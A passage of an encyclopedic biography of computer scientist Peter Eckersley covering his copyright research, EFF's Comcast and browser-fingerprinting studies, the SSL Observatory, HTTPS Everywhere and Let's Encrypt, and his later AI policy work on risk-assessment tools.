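# Peter Eckersley: from encrypting the web to the AI Objectives Institute

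## From Melbourne to EFF: copyright research and tests of what the internet reveals

Peter Eckersley (1978–2022) was an Australian computer scientist who spent most of his working life at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a San Francisco nonprofit that defends civil liberties online through lawsuits, campaigns and software. His best-known project is Let's Encrypt, which gives websites free encryption certificates. In his last years he worked on the aims and risks of artificial intelligence. His main posts were:

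- 2006–2018: EFF, as staff technologist and later as technology projects director, chief computer scientist and head of AI policy
- 2018–2020: Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies and civil-society groups, as its first director of research
- 2021–2022: AI Objectives Institute, as co-founder and chief scientist

His homepage, *About Peter Eckersley*, also lists a visiting senior fellowship at OpenAI.

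HTTPS is the encrypted form of the protocol that carries web pages. It stops anyone on the network between a reader and a site from reading or altering the page. A certificate is a signed file that lets a browser check that an encryption key belongs to the site it is visiting, since encryption is little use if an impostor holds the key. An objective function, which matters for Eckersley's AI work, is a rule for scoring or ranking outcomes, and a system tries to do well by that rule. For example, a video site might score its recommendations by minutes watched.

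Eckersley came from Melbourne and majored in mathematics, physics and computer science at the university there, according to the Internet Hall of Fame. He also volunteered at Computerbank Victoria, where he helped refurbish old computers and install Linux on them for people who were unemployed or on low incomes. In 2009 he became a founding member of Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to charity. His doctorate was in computer science and law. He published its central proposal in 2004, joined EFF in 2006, submitted the thesis in April 2011 and finished the revisions in January 2012.

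### Paying artists without restricting copies

Eckersley's thesis, *Digital Copyright & The Alternatives* (2012), is about an economic puzzle. A song stored as a file costs almost nothing to copy, and one listener's copy takes nothing away from anyone else's. Economists call such things public goods when it is also hard to keep people from having them. Markets tend to undersupply public goods because each person would rather enjoy them and let others pay. Copyright law addresses this by forbidding copying, which makes the file scarce enough to sell. Eckersley described this as "hacking" the marketplace and asked how ugly a hack it was. It is ugly because people who would have enjoyed the song, but not at its price, go without it even though a copy for them would have cost almost nothing.

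He compared four arrangements. Under the copyright of his day, which he labelled "weak", people bought some files and pirated others. "Strong" copyright would add digital rights management (DRM), locks in software and hardware tight enough to make piracy economically insignificant. Under "information anarchy", anyone could copy for non-commercial purposes, and artists would live on advertising, donations and any other income they could find. The fourth was his own proposal, the "virtual market", which he had introduced in *Virtual Markets for Virtual Goods* (2004), an article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*.

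In outline, a virtual market would have the government legalise non-commercial file sharing and raise a fund, either from income tax or from a levy on things like internet connections and blank media. Software would record what people play and read, or collect their votes, from everybody or from a sample. A handful of government computers would then use this data to calculate payments to artists and authors. Part of the appeal was security. A DRM system can be attacked in every home that uses it, and once one person cracks a film and shares it, nobody can recall the copies. Cheats could fake plays or votes in a virtual market, but there would be few critical machines to protect, and the administrators could reclaim money paid out by mistake.

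Eckersley worked out the case of music in the most detail. He estimated that prices keep 35 to 49% of the possible value of recorded music from reaching anyone, so free copying would raise its value by 55 to 98% if musicians went on producing as much. A fund to replace artists' income would need to collect about 34% of the possible value. Dividing the lost value by the size of the fund gives the break-even point, at which each dollar of tax wastes between $1.03 and $1.45 elsewhere in the economy. Drawing on the public finance literature, he estimated the actual waste per dollar at 7 to 27 cents for a levy and 22 to 50 cents for income tax.

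That margin is wide, but it depends on the 34%, which comes from one economist's data on music downloads, and on the assumption that a public fund would motivate musicians about as well as sales do. Eckersley also conceded that the economist Liebowitz's objections would be much stronger if a government set the fund's size arbitrarily, so he wanted it adjusted regularly based on measured demand.

His other conclusions gave copyright abolitionists less support than one might expect from someone who went to work at EFF. He found that information anarchy cost little to run but paid artists too little, and he saw almost no chance that it could match existing copyright for films. He judged weak copyright better than strong copyright: better enforcement might raise investment in new work by about 20%, but it would destroy 18 to 32% of the value of music and add at least $20 to the cost of each device.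 He thought the case for virtual markets was strongest for music, books and websites, but even there he asked for experiments and did not claim proof. He blamed international treaties for making such experiments hard by pushing nearly every country towards the same rules. He argued that policy should start from objectives and then look for rules that meet them, an approach he later brought to AI.

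### The Comcast tests

When Eckersley arrived at EFF, a staff technologist mostly advised the lawyers and activists and kept their arguments technically correct. EFF's obituary of him credits him and Seth Schoen, the organisation's first staff technologist, with widening the job by building software themselves and recruiting others to build more. The Comcast affair came early in that change, in 2007, and called for both technical advice and new software.

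Comcast was then the second largest internet provider in the United States. Around May 2007, its customers began to complain that BitTorrent, a protocol for sharing files directly between users, had stopped working properly. One of them, Robb Topolski, logged his traffic and found "reset" packets he could not explain. A packet is a small unit of data sent over the internet, and a reset packet normally means that the computer at the other end has closed the connection. Ordinary software responds by closing its own side. When EFF asked Comcast about the complaints, a representative replied that the company did not block or target any application or protocol.

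The complaints continued, so EFF ran its own tests, which it first described in a post in October 2007. The testers connected one computer to a Comcast line and another to a different network, with no firewall or address-sharing software at either end that could have altered the traffic. They then tried to download files from the Comcast machine with BitTorrent while Wireshark, a packet-logging program, ran on both computers. Unless the network forges packets, every packet that one computer receives from the other's address also appears in the other's log of sent packets.

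*Packet Forgery by ISPs*, the fuller report published that November (Eckersley, von Lohmann and Schoen, 2007), describes Alice receiving a burst of resets, typically three to five, that bore Bob's address but did not appear in Bob's log. Bob also received resets that seemed to come from Alice but that she had never sent. Some machine between them was impersonating each to the other.

The mismatch did not yet show whose machine was responsible, so the testers repeated the transfer on Comcast lines in California and Oregon and on connections from other providers, including AT&T, Sonic and some overseas providers. In more than a dozen tests, they saw jamming only on incoming connections to Comcast customers. Topolski, the Oregon customer, also switched on a virtual private network, which encrypted his traffic and routed it through another provider, and the resets disappeared. The report still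 uses "almost certainly" to describe Comcast's role, which seems about right because all the evidence came from outside the company.

Comcast said publicly that it was postponing some transfers, not stopping them. In a *New York Times* report quoted in Princeton CITP's *Comcast and Net Neutrality*, an executive compared it to getting a busy signal and trying again. Eckersley and colleagues replied that this was true only in special cases, such as when another user was offering the same file. If the Comcast customer had the only copy, the download failed. They also tested whether congestion explained the interference. A 500-kilobyte file offered after the line had been idle for a day drew the same resets as traffic did after the customer had uploaded about 500 megabytes, so Comcast did not seem to be singling out heavy users. They could not fully work out how Comcast chose its targets, or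 reliably reproduce reports of interference with large web downloads.

Topolski spotted the resets first, and the Associated Press ran similar tests and broke the story. EFF added controls and published a method that other engineers could repeat. Eckersley repeated the test in the home of an *SF Weekly* journalist, where a transfer to a computer in Melbourne stopped almost as soon as it began, according to Boing Boing's *Is Comcast really blocking P2P?* (2008). He also helped launch Switzerland, a tool that warned users when their provider was tampering with their traffic. Comcast later said it was moving to a "protocol neutral" approach. Network researchers then recorded forged resets aimed at new connections of every kind, including web browsing and email, during busy hours.

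### Panopticlick and the browser fingerprint

The next experiment tested what people's own browsers reveal. Websites commonly recognise returning visitors with cookies, small files they store on the visitor's computer, which the visitor can delete. But a browser also sends details of its version and settings so that sites can display pages properly. An unusual enough combination of these details, called a browser fingerprint, identifies the browser without a cookie and leaves nothing on the computer to find or delete.

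EFF first ran a smaller test. For 36 hours in September 2009, it examined only the "user agent", the line of text that identifies a browser's version and operating system, and found that this line alone carried about 10.5 bits of identifying information on average. In January 2010, on the day he spoke at a privacy event held by the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, Eckersley launched Panopticlick, a website that tested a visitor's whole fingerprint and immediately reported how rare it was. The journalist Julia Angwin, who was in the audience, recalled in The Markup that the demonstration did more to make tracking real than anything she had been planning. She later hired a technologist for her *Wall Street Journal* series on tracking.

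Eckersley published the results that year as *How Unique Is Your Web Browser?*. Between 27 January and 15 February the site received 1,043,426 hits. He set a cookie where the browser allowed it and stored a scrambled form of the visitor's network address, and used both to weed out repeat visits, which left 470,161 browsers. For each he had eight measurements. The last column gives the average amount of identifying information in each, taken alone:

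| Measurement | How the site obtained it | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Plugins and their versions | JavaScript | 15.4 |
| Installed fonts | Flash or Java | 13.9 |
| User agent | Sent with every page request | 10.0 |
| Accepted file types, languages and encodings | Sent with every page request | 6.09 |
| Screen resolution | JavaScript | 4.83 |
| Time zone | JavaScript | 3.04 |
| "Supercookies" (other storage that can hold an identifier) | JavaScript | 2.12 |
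| Cookies on or off | Inferred from page requests | 0.353 |

Each bit of information halves the number of browsers that could be the one visiting a site. If a fraction *p* of all browsers share a value, observing it yields −log₂ *p* bits, which is one bit if half of them share it and three if an eighth do. Entropy is the average of this quantity over all browsers. If a site starts with 262,144 (2¹⁸) candidates, ten bits cut them to 256 and eighteen leave one. Eckersley measured at least 18.1 bits of entropy for the full fingerprint, which he translated as one browser in 286,777.

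The values in the table's column add up to nearly 56 bits, far above the measured 18.1, partly because they overlap. For example, a user agent that identifies a Mac already narrows down the likely fonts. The sample was also too small to yield more than 18.8 bits, even if all 470,161 browsers had been different, which is why Eckersley called his figure a lower bound.

In the sample, 83.6% of browsers had a fingerprint that no other browser shared, and among those with Flash or Java the share was 94.2%. Phones were harder to tell apart because they had fewer plugins to report. Fingerprints also changed often, with upgrades and new fonts. Of 8,833 people who accepted cookies and whose visits spanned more than a day, 37.4% returned with a different fingerprint. Eckersley showed that these changes often failed to protect privacy by writing a simple program to match old fingerprints to new ones.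 It searched for earlier fingerprints that differed in only one of the eight measurements, and guessed only when it found a single candidate and the change looked plausible. It guessed in about two-thirds of cases, and 99.1% of the guesses were right.

Some privacy tools made their users easier to identify because so few other people used them. Browsers that blocked Flash averaged 18.7 bits of identifying information, and all seven users of Browzar, a browser marketed for privacy, had unique fingerprints. Eckersley recommended that browser makers stop handing over complete lists of plugins and fonts and report less precise version numbers, even if that made bugs harder for programmers to trace. He also wanted policymakers to treat fingerprint records as potentially personal data.

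Eckersley declined to estimate browser uniqueness for the web as a whole because he thought the sample behind these numbers was too biased. Most visitors had heard of Panopticlick through Slashdot, Boing Boing and similar sites, so they tended to be technical people who worried about privacy and were more likely to have unusual configurations. The site also encouraged experimenting, since visitors could change a setting and test again.

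Eight years later, *Hiding in the Crowd* (Gómez-Boix, Laperdrix and Baudry, 2018) reported a much lower figure for a more ordinary audience. The study collected 2,067,942 fingerprints from the weather and political news pages of one of the top 15 French websites. Only 33.6% were unique (35.7% on personal computers and 18.5% on mobile devices). Part of the gap has causes other than the audience. Browsers had dropped many plugins in the meantime, and a browser is more likely to match another in a sample four times as large. Yet AmIUnique, a volunteer site much like Panopticlick, had collected the same 17 attributes only about two years before the French study, and about 90% of its desktop fingerprints were unique. Self-selection therefore probably inflated the early figures a good deal. Even at the lower rate, some 694,000 devices were identifiable on a single website, and Gómez-Boix and colleagues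 found that many of the shared fingerprints would become unique if one feature changed.

The 2010 paper's method has lasted better than its 83.6% figure, which should not be treated as a fact about the web. Berke, Bacis and colleagues (2024), in *How Unique is Whose Web Browser?*, call the paper the canonical work on fingerprinting. They note that Chromium browsers now return a fixed list of plugins, so the most informative measurement in Eckersley's data no longer helps to tell those browsers apart. They studied 8,400 paid American participants instead of volunteers and found the risk higher for older people and those on lower incomes. They also cite a finding that over a third of the top 500 American websites use fingerprinting, so browser makers have reduced the problem but not ended it. Panopticlick was meant to show people that fingerprinting was possible, and EFF added a test of tracker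 blockers to it in 2015. EFF relaunched it in 2020 as Cover Your Tracks, which it describes as a way to help people resist fingerprinting.

### The blacklist bills

Eckersley returned to copyright in September 2010 to oppose a bill before the US Senate, the Combating Online Infringement and Counterfeits Act (COICA). It would have let the Attorney General obtain court orders to disable web domains "dedicated to infringing activities". Internet providers would have had to censor entries in the domain name system (DNS), the directory that turns a site's name into a network address. On the evening of Monday 27 September, Eckersley wrote to a mailing list of network operators under the heading *EFF needs your help to stop the Senate's DNS censorship bill* (2010), seeking signatures from engineers who had helped build the internet. He warned that the Judiciary Committee was due to pass the bill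 that Wednesday and that 14 of the committee's 19 members were sponsors.

EFF published the open letter the next day with 87 names, and the count ended at 96. The letter opposed COICA, though some later accounts say it opposed the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA), which wasn't introduced until 2011. The committee still approved COICA unanimously on 18 November, as the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Congress Should Amend COICA, Think Tank Argues* (2010) reported. COICA never became law, but SOPA in the House and its companion bill in the Senate, PIPA, took up the same idea. In December 2011, 83 engineers wrote to Congress against both bills. Their letter, which CircleID's *Over 80 Internet Inventors and Engineers Send Open Letter to US Congress* (2011) reprinted, mentions the earlier one.

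By then the campaign had spread far beyond engineers. One of its main organisers was the programmer and activist Aaron Swartz, a friend and former housemate of Eckersley's. In a speech broadcast by Democracy Now!, Swartz said his involvement began in September 2010, when "my friend Peter" phoned and told him to look at COICA. Swartz replied that he did not care about copyright law. He did not give Peter's surname, but the date and the friendship suggest he meant Eckersley. According to EFF's obituary, Swartz called Eckersley, but Swartz's account is first-hand, ten years older, and fits better with the email to the network operators.

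Swartz's organisation, Demand Progress, worked closely with EFF against SOPA. EFF recounts that after websites blacked out their pages in protest in January 2012, millions of people complained to Congress and support for the bills collapsed. EFF's obituary of Eckersley calls him a driving force, but his share of the credit is hard to judge, because obituaries tend to praise and many people contributed to a protest of that size. Eckersley's colleague Micah Lee recalls in *Stories about Peter Eckersley* (2022) that when federal prosecutors charged Swartz with computer crimes, Eckersley dropped his other work to organise a campaign in Swartz's defence. Lee built the campaign's website, but Swartz took his own life in January 2013, before they could launch it.

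## Encrypting the web: the SSL Observatory, HTTPS Everywhere and Let's Encrypt

In 2010 EFF launched a campaign to move every website from plain HTTP to HTTPS, and it became the largest part of Eckersley's work there. Most pages then travelled unencrypted. *Let's Encrypt*, a 2019 paper that Eckersley wrote with Aas, Barnes and others, reports that 55 to 70% of page loads were still unencrypted in 2015. Some internet providers inserted advertisements into these pages, and governments used the unencrypted traffic for surveillance and censorship.

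Encrypting a site was expensive and tedious. The owner needed a certificate from a certificate authority, an organisation whose certificates browsers accept. In 2015 the five largest commercial authorities charged an average of $178 a year for a certificate covering one domain. The owner also had to generate a key, prove control of the domain by hand and edit the server's configuration, and installation alone often took over an hour. The owner had to repeat all this every year or so, and about a fifth of certificates expired before anyone renewed them.

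The certificates also had a weakness, because browsers accepted any authority's signature for any site. A bank that chose its authority carefully was still exposed to the mistakes of all the others. Eckersley began with this second problem.

### The SSL Observatory

In 2010 it was hard to count the authorities. Mozilla's browser listed 124 "root" certificates from about 60 organisations, but a root authority can sign certificates that let other organisations act as authorities, and the browser's list didn't show those. Eckersley and Jesse Burns, of the security firm iSEC Partners, decided to find them by downloading every certificate visible on the public internet. They called the project the SSL Observatory, after the older name for TLS, the encryption HTTPS uses. The Dutch foundation NLnet paid for it. NLnet's *HTTPS-Obs* (2010) gives a second aim, which was to look for attacks in which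 someone intercepts traffic with a certificate that an authority has signed.

Eckersley and Burns (2010), in *An Observatory for the SSLiverse*, described the equipment as three low-end servers and "2-3 months worth of patience". The servers ran Nmap, a program that finds machines accepting connections, across all allocated addresses in IPv4, the internet's main addressing system. A second program then contacted each machine that had answered on port 443, which HTTPS uses. It began an encrypted connection, saved the certificate and the chain of signatures behind it, and disconnected before exchanging keys.

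About 16.2 million addresses answered, 10.8 million of them began an encrypted connection, and about 4.3 million offered a certificate chain that browsers would accept. Those chains relied on 1,482 certificates that could act as certificate authorities, belonging to 651 organisations. The US Department of Homeland Security and the telecoms company Etisalat each held one. *Is the SSLiverse a Safe Place?*, a talk by Eckersley and Burns on a second scan, placed the authorities in about 52 countries.

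The scans also turned up certificates that no careful authority would have signed:

- More than 6,000 valid certificates vouched for "localhost", the name every computer uses for itself. Others covered private addresses such as 192.168.1.2, which countless home networks share.
- About 28,000 certificates used keys from a faulty version of the Debian operating system's encryption software. The fault left at most about 131,000 possible keys, few enough for an attacker to try them all. Browsers would have accepted 530 of these certificates, and the authorities had revoked only 73. Comodo had revoked 29 of its 30 and Equifax none of its 140.
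- Authorities had broken the rules for "extended validation" certificates, a costlier type that was supposed to involve stricter checks. In 127 cases the keys were too short for the certificate's expiry date.

The figure of 651 was still disputed in 2013, when Phillip Hallam-Baker, who had written about security for Comodo's blog, called such counts bogus in the mailing-list thread *DNSNMC deprecates Certificate Authorities and fixes HTTPS security*. He argued that an intermediate certificate is not a separate authority, and that half the "authorities" on EFF's map came from one German academic network, which kept the signing keys itself. The second scan shows 252 subordinate certificates under one Deutsche Telekom root. That is well short of half of 1,482, but it suggests that fewer than 651 organisations could sign certificates on their own. Even critics of the system who worked in the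 industry put the number in the hundreds.

A central scan was also poorly suited to catching interceptions, since an attacker may show the false certificate only to the victim. Eckersley and Burns therefore designed a decentralised version, in which browsers would report the certificates they received. The reports would go through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, so that EFF could not learn who visited which site. In a mailing-list exchange titled "other runs?", Eckersley said EFF would bundle the decentralised version with HTTPS Everywhere.

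EFF has since archived the Observatory, which it had not updated in more than ten years, and refers researchers to Censys and crt.sh, two searchable collections of certificates. But Böck (2022) notes in *In memory of Peter Eckersley* that the Observatory's method, scanning the whole internet, is now a common tool of security research.

### HTTPS Everywhere

In 2010, some sites already had certificates but sent visitors to the unencrypted version unless they requested the encrypted one. Eckersley wrote the first version of HTTPS Everywhere, a browser extension that made that request for them. It used rulesets, each of which listed the domains it covered and contained instructions for rewriting their addresses. The simplest rules changed "http" to "https" before the browser sent its request. Some sites needed more complicated rules, for example because they kept their encrypted pages at a different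 address or encrypted only some of their pages. Contributors added the rules by hand.

HTTPS Everywhere could only redirect people to encrypted pages that existed, so it couldn't help with sites that had no certificate. Micah Lee, who took over the project from Eckersley, recalls in *Stories about Peter Eckersley* that the two often talked about this. They thought the real obstacle was the price of certificates, which Lee blames on a "certificate authority cartel".

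In April 2021 HTTPS Everywhere began to use a list from the search company DuckDuckGo. gHacks' *HTTPS Everywhere to use DuckDuckGo's Smarter Encryption before reaching End of Life* describes the list as automatically built and covering more sites. By then the main browsers had their own HTTPS-only settings. EFF said the extension's goal had always been to become redundant. EFF stopped actively developing the extension at the end of 2021 and set its retirement for January 2023.

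Eckersley also worked on Privacy Badger, a browser extension that EFF released in 2014 and still distributes. It blocks companies that appear, from their behaviour, to track people from one site to another, a practice that Panopticlick had helped to publicise.

### Sovereign Keys

The weakness that the Observatory had mapped caused serious harm in 2011. Laurie recounts in *Certificate Transparency* that an attacker used a false certificate that August to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. The certificate came from DigiNotar, a Dutch authority that had known for over a month that its systems had been broken into. Investigators found at least 531 fraudulent certificates, and DigiNotar was bankrupt by late September. Tschofenig and Lear (2013) point out in *Evolving the Web Public Key Infrastructure* that some of the certificates were for Google's services, although Google had never been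 a DigiNotar customer.

Eckersley published his proposed solution, Sovereign Keys, on 18 November 2011. A site's owner would create a long-term key and enter it in a public record that anyone could add to but nobody could alter. To make the entry, the owner would need an ordinary certificate or equivalent proof from the domain name system. From then on, the site would sign its everyday certificates with the sovereign key, and browsers would reject any certificate without that signature, including one that an attacker had tricked an authority into issuing for a false key.

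Between 10 and 20 "timeline servers" would hold the master copies of the record, and many more machines would mirror them. The design required little trust in any of these servers, because browsers could check their work mathematically and the keys would survive as long as one server remained trustworthy.

Eckersley also wanted to abolish certificate warnings. Most warnings have innocent causes, such as an expired certificate, so people learn to click past them. A May 2011 attack on Facebook users in Syria would have triggered a warning for every victim, but EFF thought many had probably logged in anyway. With Sovereign Keys, the browser would try to reach the real site by another route, ideally through Tor, and would report the site as unreachable if that failed.

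According to Tschofenig and Lear, the design would have required new browser software, changes to websites and a new set of servers to run the record. Site owners would have gained nothing until browsers supported it, and browser makers had little reason to support it before sites used it. Aas and colleagues, Eckersley among them, later gave this as the reason that Sovereign Keys and several similar schemes stalled. Owners would also have needed careful backups, since losing such a strong key could lock them out of their own site's identity. Eckersley's announcement, which Hodges (2011) forwarded to an engineering list in *Sovereign Keys*, calls the plan "long-term, moderately ambitious". According to Böck, nobody ever put it into practice.

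Google was developing a related scheme, Certificate Transparency, which did succeed. It also relies on public records that nobody can quietly alter, and the post *what do we do about untrustworthy certificate authorities* (2012), on the writer Cory Doctorow's website, discusses the two schemes together for that reason. In Google's scheme, authorities log the certificates they issue, and site owners can watch the logs for certificates they did not request. This exposes a false certificate but does not prevent its issue, so it offered less protection than Sovereign Keys promised. But authorities and browsers could join gradually, and sites did not each need a long-term key.

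### Three teams and one authority

For his next project, Eckersley worked within the existing system of certificate authorities and tried to remove the cost and labour of using it. In 2012 he met Alex Halderman of the University of Michigan at the RSA Conference, a large security event, and the two began planning software to automate certificates. *Remembering Peter Eckersley*, by the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), says this work included early designs for what became ACME, the protocol that Let's Encrypt uses. Meanwhile, Josh Aas and Eric Rescorla at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, were planning a free authority. The two groups learned of each other's work, merged in May 2013 and founded ISRG, a nonprofit, to run the combined project. Schoen (2022), in *Peter Eckersley, may his memory be a blessing*, credits Eckersley with much of the initiative in merging the three institutions'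 teams.

Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance began a month after the merger, when the project was already under way, and helped it find support. One leaked slide had a smiley face at the point where Google removed encryption from its users' traffic. In its tribute to Eckersley, EFF recalls that he used the picture to build a coalition. By late 2014 Akamai, Cisco, EFF and Mozilla had promised money. EFF also says that he persisted through widespread disbelief, and that his single-mindedness could lead him to "step on toes and gloss over problems".

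A new authority faced the same problem as Sovereign Keys: browsers would not recognise its signature, and older devices might take years to do so. The founders first tried to buy an established authority's root, at an estimated price of $1 million to $8 million. When that failed, they persuaded an existing authority, IdenTrust, to vouch for theirs. Under the agreement, signed in October 2014, Let's Encrypt certificates would work in nearly every browser from the first day. The service opened to the public on 3 December 2015.

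Besides working on the early designs and the coalition, Eckersley led development of the first program that websites used to obtain certificates, working with Schoen and James Kasten of Michigan. He later sat on ISRG's board. Richard Barnes, Jacob Hoffman-Andrews and Jeff Hodges started work on the authority's own software, and Aas ran the organisation and helped negotiate the agreement with IdenTrust.

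### How a site gets a certificate

Suppose a bookshop runs its website on its own server. Its owner installs a program that speaks ACME, and the following exchange takes place without anyone's help:

1. The program creates an account key and registers the public half of it with Let's Encrypt.
2. It orders a certificate for the shop's domain.
3. Let's Encrypt sends back a random token and a choice of challenges.
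4. The program puts a file containing the token at a prescribed address on the shop's website and reports that it is ready.
5. Let's Encrypt fetches the file. If the contents are right, it accepts that the program controls the domain.
6. The program sends the public key that the site will use. Let's Encrypt signs a certificate for that key, after entering it in the Certificate Transparency logs, and the program collects it.

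ACME has no separate procedure for renewal, so the program orders a new certificate before the old one expires. The shop could also prove control by placing the token in its domain name records. In the 90 days before 22 September 2019, 86% of successful challenges used the web file and 13% used domain records.

The fifth step assumes that a stranger can't answer in the shop's place, and that assumption has failed more than once. In 2015 Kasten and Eckersley noticed a problem on servers that host many customers' sites. If a request for an encrypted page named a site without HTTPS, the common server program Apache would answer with the first encrypted site in its configuration. A customer who owned that first site could therefore have passed the challenge for a neighbour's domain, so the team required the file to travel over plain HTTP. In early 2018 the researcher Franz Rosén found a similar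 flaw in another type of challenge. Let's Encrypt disabled that challenge at once, restored it only for hosts known to be safe, and eventually replaced it. An attacker who can redirect internet traffic can still intercept the check, so by 2019 Let's Encrypt was testing a defence that checks each domain from several networks at once.

Eckersley's client program became Certbot. Most such programs only fetch a certificate, but Certbot also installs it by editing the server's configuration, and undoes its edits if a test fails. The editing was one of the hardest parts to build, because neither the Apache nor the Nginx web server offers a clean way for other software to change its settings. In the winter of 2018–19, Certbot accounted for half of the network addresses requesting certificates but only about 16% of the certificates, which suggests that it mainly served people who ran single servers.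 ISRG wrote in 2022 that Eckersley's former team at EFF still maintained it.

The founders chose to make certificates free, automatic and short-lived, and each choice depended on the others. An authority that gives away millions of certificates can't pay staff to check them, and ISRG ran the whole operation on about $3 million in 2018. Automation works badly with payment, since an expired credit card can stop a renewal. An earlier authority, StartCom, had offered free certificates for non-commercial use but charged to revoke them, a problem in 2014, when the Heartbleed bug forced many sites to replace their keys.

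Let's Encrypt made its certificates valid for 90 days, when other authorities offered a year or more. The shorter lifetime limits how long a stolen key is useful. It also pushed site owners to automate renewal, since few people want to renew by hand every quarter. This seems to have worked, as in 2019 2.2% of leading sites with Let's Encrypt certificates were serving expired ones, compared with 3.9% of all HTTPS sites.

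### How much of the growth was its doing

By January 2019 Let's Encrypt had issued 538 million certificates and accounted for 57% of all valid certificates on the web. By the time Eckersley died in September 2022, it had issued over a billion, for more than 280 million websites. According to ISRG (2019), the encrypted share of page loads worldwide rose from 39% when Let's Encrypt began to over 80% four years later. EFF reported that several measurements exceeded 90% by 2021.

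Most of the rise in encrypted page loads must have come through certificate authorities other than Let's Encrypt, whose certificates are mostly on small sites. In 2019 they protected 35% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular, but only 5% of those in the top thousand and under 4% of the new encrypted connections made by a test version of Firefox. Aas and colleagues also followed 141,000 sites that stayed popular from 2015 to January 2019. The number without encryption fell from 62,142 to 20,362. Let's Encrypt served 30,229 of the sites by the end, but Comodo had gained more than 14,000 and DigiCert more than 16,000.

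Other factors also helped encryption spread. The Snowden disclosures made it a public issue, and in 2014 Google began to favour encrypted sites slightly in its search rankings. Chrome and Firefox later began marking unencrypted pages as insecure, which gave even indifferent owners a reason to act. Hosting companies set up much of the encryption on small sites. About half the domains with a Let's Encrypt certificate in 2019 had got it through cPanel, a control panel that many hosts provide, often without the site's owner having to do anything.

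Still, browser makers could hardly have marked every unencrypted site as insecure if encryption had cost each owner $178 a year. Let's Encrypt made it reasonable to expect HTTPS from a village choir's website or a personal blog, which seems a fairer measure of its importance than its share of traffic. The Internet Hall of Fame, which inducted Eckersley posthumously in 2023, cites the Observatory and HTTPS Everywhere alongside Let's Encrypt and Certbot.

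### Phishing and court orders

The most common complaint about Let's Encrypt is that it helps criminals. By some measures, more than half of phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, were using HTTPS by 2018, many with Let's Encrypt certificates. People had been told for years to look for the padlock, which fake bank sites could now display too.

Aas and colleagues reply that a certificate shows only that a connection reaches the domain in the address bar. A certificate authority sees a site briefly when it issues a certificate, and the site's contents can change an hour later. Its only penalty is to deny a certificate to a whole domain, even if the trouble is a single bad advertisement on a large news site. Let's Encrypt once checked applicants against Google's list of dangerous sites but stopped. The founders think browsers can help more because they can block individual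 pages, and they welcome the move from highlighting encrypted sites to warning about unencrypted ones. The argument is sound about what authorities can do, but it is less help to people who had learned to trust the padlock and came across a convincing fake site before browsers changed the signal.

Another worry was that the American government would exploit a certificate authority based in its own country. Techdirt's *Will New Free Certificate Authority Help Or Hinder Online Security?* relayed a prediction that courts would order Let's Encrypt to hand over "super master keys" for impersonating any site. As of 2019, nobody had compelled Let's Encrypt to issue a certificate, and its use of public logs would make a false one easier to notice. The danger also predated Let's Encrypt, since a government could put the same pressure on any of the authorities that Eckersley and Burns had counted in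 2010.

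## AI policy, the Partnership on AI and the case against a single utility function

Eckersley began working on AI while he was still at EFF. In June 2017 he launched a project to find out how much of the excitement about the field reflected real progress. As he described it in *EFF Launches New AI Progress Measurement Project*, the project divided AI into problems such as game playing, reading comprehension and computer vision, and tracked results on each. EFF wanted to know which kinds of AI it would soon have to deal with in law and policy. It put the data in a public notebook that researchers could add to. The project did not last, and according to a notice in EFF's *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (2017), the data stop that year.

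At the NIPS machine-learning conference that December, the philosopher Amanda Askell presented Eckersley's poster on what impossibility theorems in ethics mean for AI. In February 2018 he and 25 co-authors, led by Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin, published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The paper warned that AI would make existing attacks such as phishing cheaper and new kinds of attack possible, and urged researchers to plan for the misuse of their own work.

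Eckersley addressed his last large AI paper at EFF, *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage* (2018), to the military. Google had just announced, after employee protests, that it would not continue its work on Project Maven, which supplied AI to the American drone programme. Eckersley argued that machine learning was easy to fool, ran on computers that attackers could break into, and behaved unpredictably in conditions it had not been trained for. He thought the greatest danger was that rival automated systems would react to each other and start or escalate a conflict by accident. He advised armed forces to keep AI out of target selection, fire control and most command roles, to use it in areas such as logistics and defensive cybersecurity, and to negotiate agreements against accidental escalation.

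### Risk scores in the courts

Later in 2018 Eckersley moved to the Partnership on AI (PAI), which by 2019 had more than 80 members, including technology companies and academic laboratories. As director of research, he led PAI's own studies and supported work elsewhere. RSA Conference's *Peter Eckersley* lists turning ethical and safety concerns into "mathematical constraints" among his interests, which fairly describes much of his work at PAI.

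In April 2019 PAI published a study of software that American courts use to predict how defendants will behave. California had passed a law, Senate Bill 10, that would have replaced cash bail with such predictions, but voters rejected it in 2020. PAI's staff wrote the study with some 30 to 40 member organisations. It names no individual authors, so it is better evidence of the research Eckersley directed than of his personal views.

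A risk-assessment tool takes facts about a defendant, such as age, criminal record and answers to a questionnaire, and compares them with the records of earlier defendants. It produces a score that estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again, and a judge may consult the score when deciding whether to hold the defendant until trial. Supporters hoped the tools would keep fewer people in jail and treat defendants more consistently than cash bail does.

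The Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* traces many of the tools' faults to their data. The tools are meant to predict crime but are trained on arrests. This matters little for bank robbery, because banks report nearly every case. But police arrest black Americans for marijuana possession much more often than white Americans, who use the drug at similar rates, so a tool trained on those arrests partly learns whom the police stop. Leaving race out does not solve this, because other information, such as whether a defendant's friends have been arrested, can act as a proxy for it.

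Judges can also misread the scores. In a study of one tool, only 35% of the people in the top category missed court or were arrested again before trial, but a judge who sees a defendant rated five out of five might assume a risk of at least 80%. Many tools combine those two outcomes in one score, although a parent who misses court for lack of childcare poses a different problem from someone likely to commit a crime. A text-message reminder might be enough to get the parent to court.

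Even with perfect data, two reasonable ideas of fairness conflict. Suppose a tool labels people "high risk" or "low risk", and in every group 60% of those labelled high and 20% of those labelled low go on to reoffend. The labels then mean the same thing for everyone. Now take two groups of 100 people, with 50 labelled high in one and 20 in the other:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 50 | 20 |
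| People who do not reoffend | 60 | 72 |
| Of these, wrongly labelled high risk | 20 (33%) | 8 (11%) |

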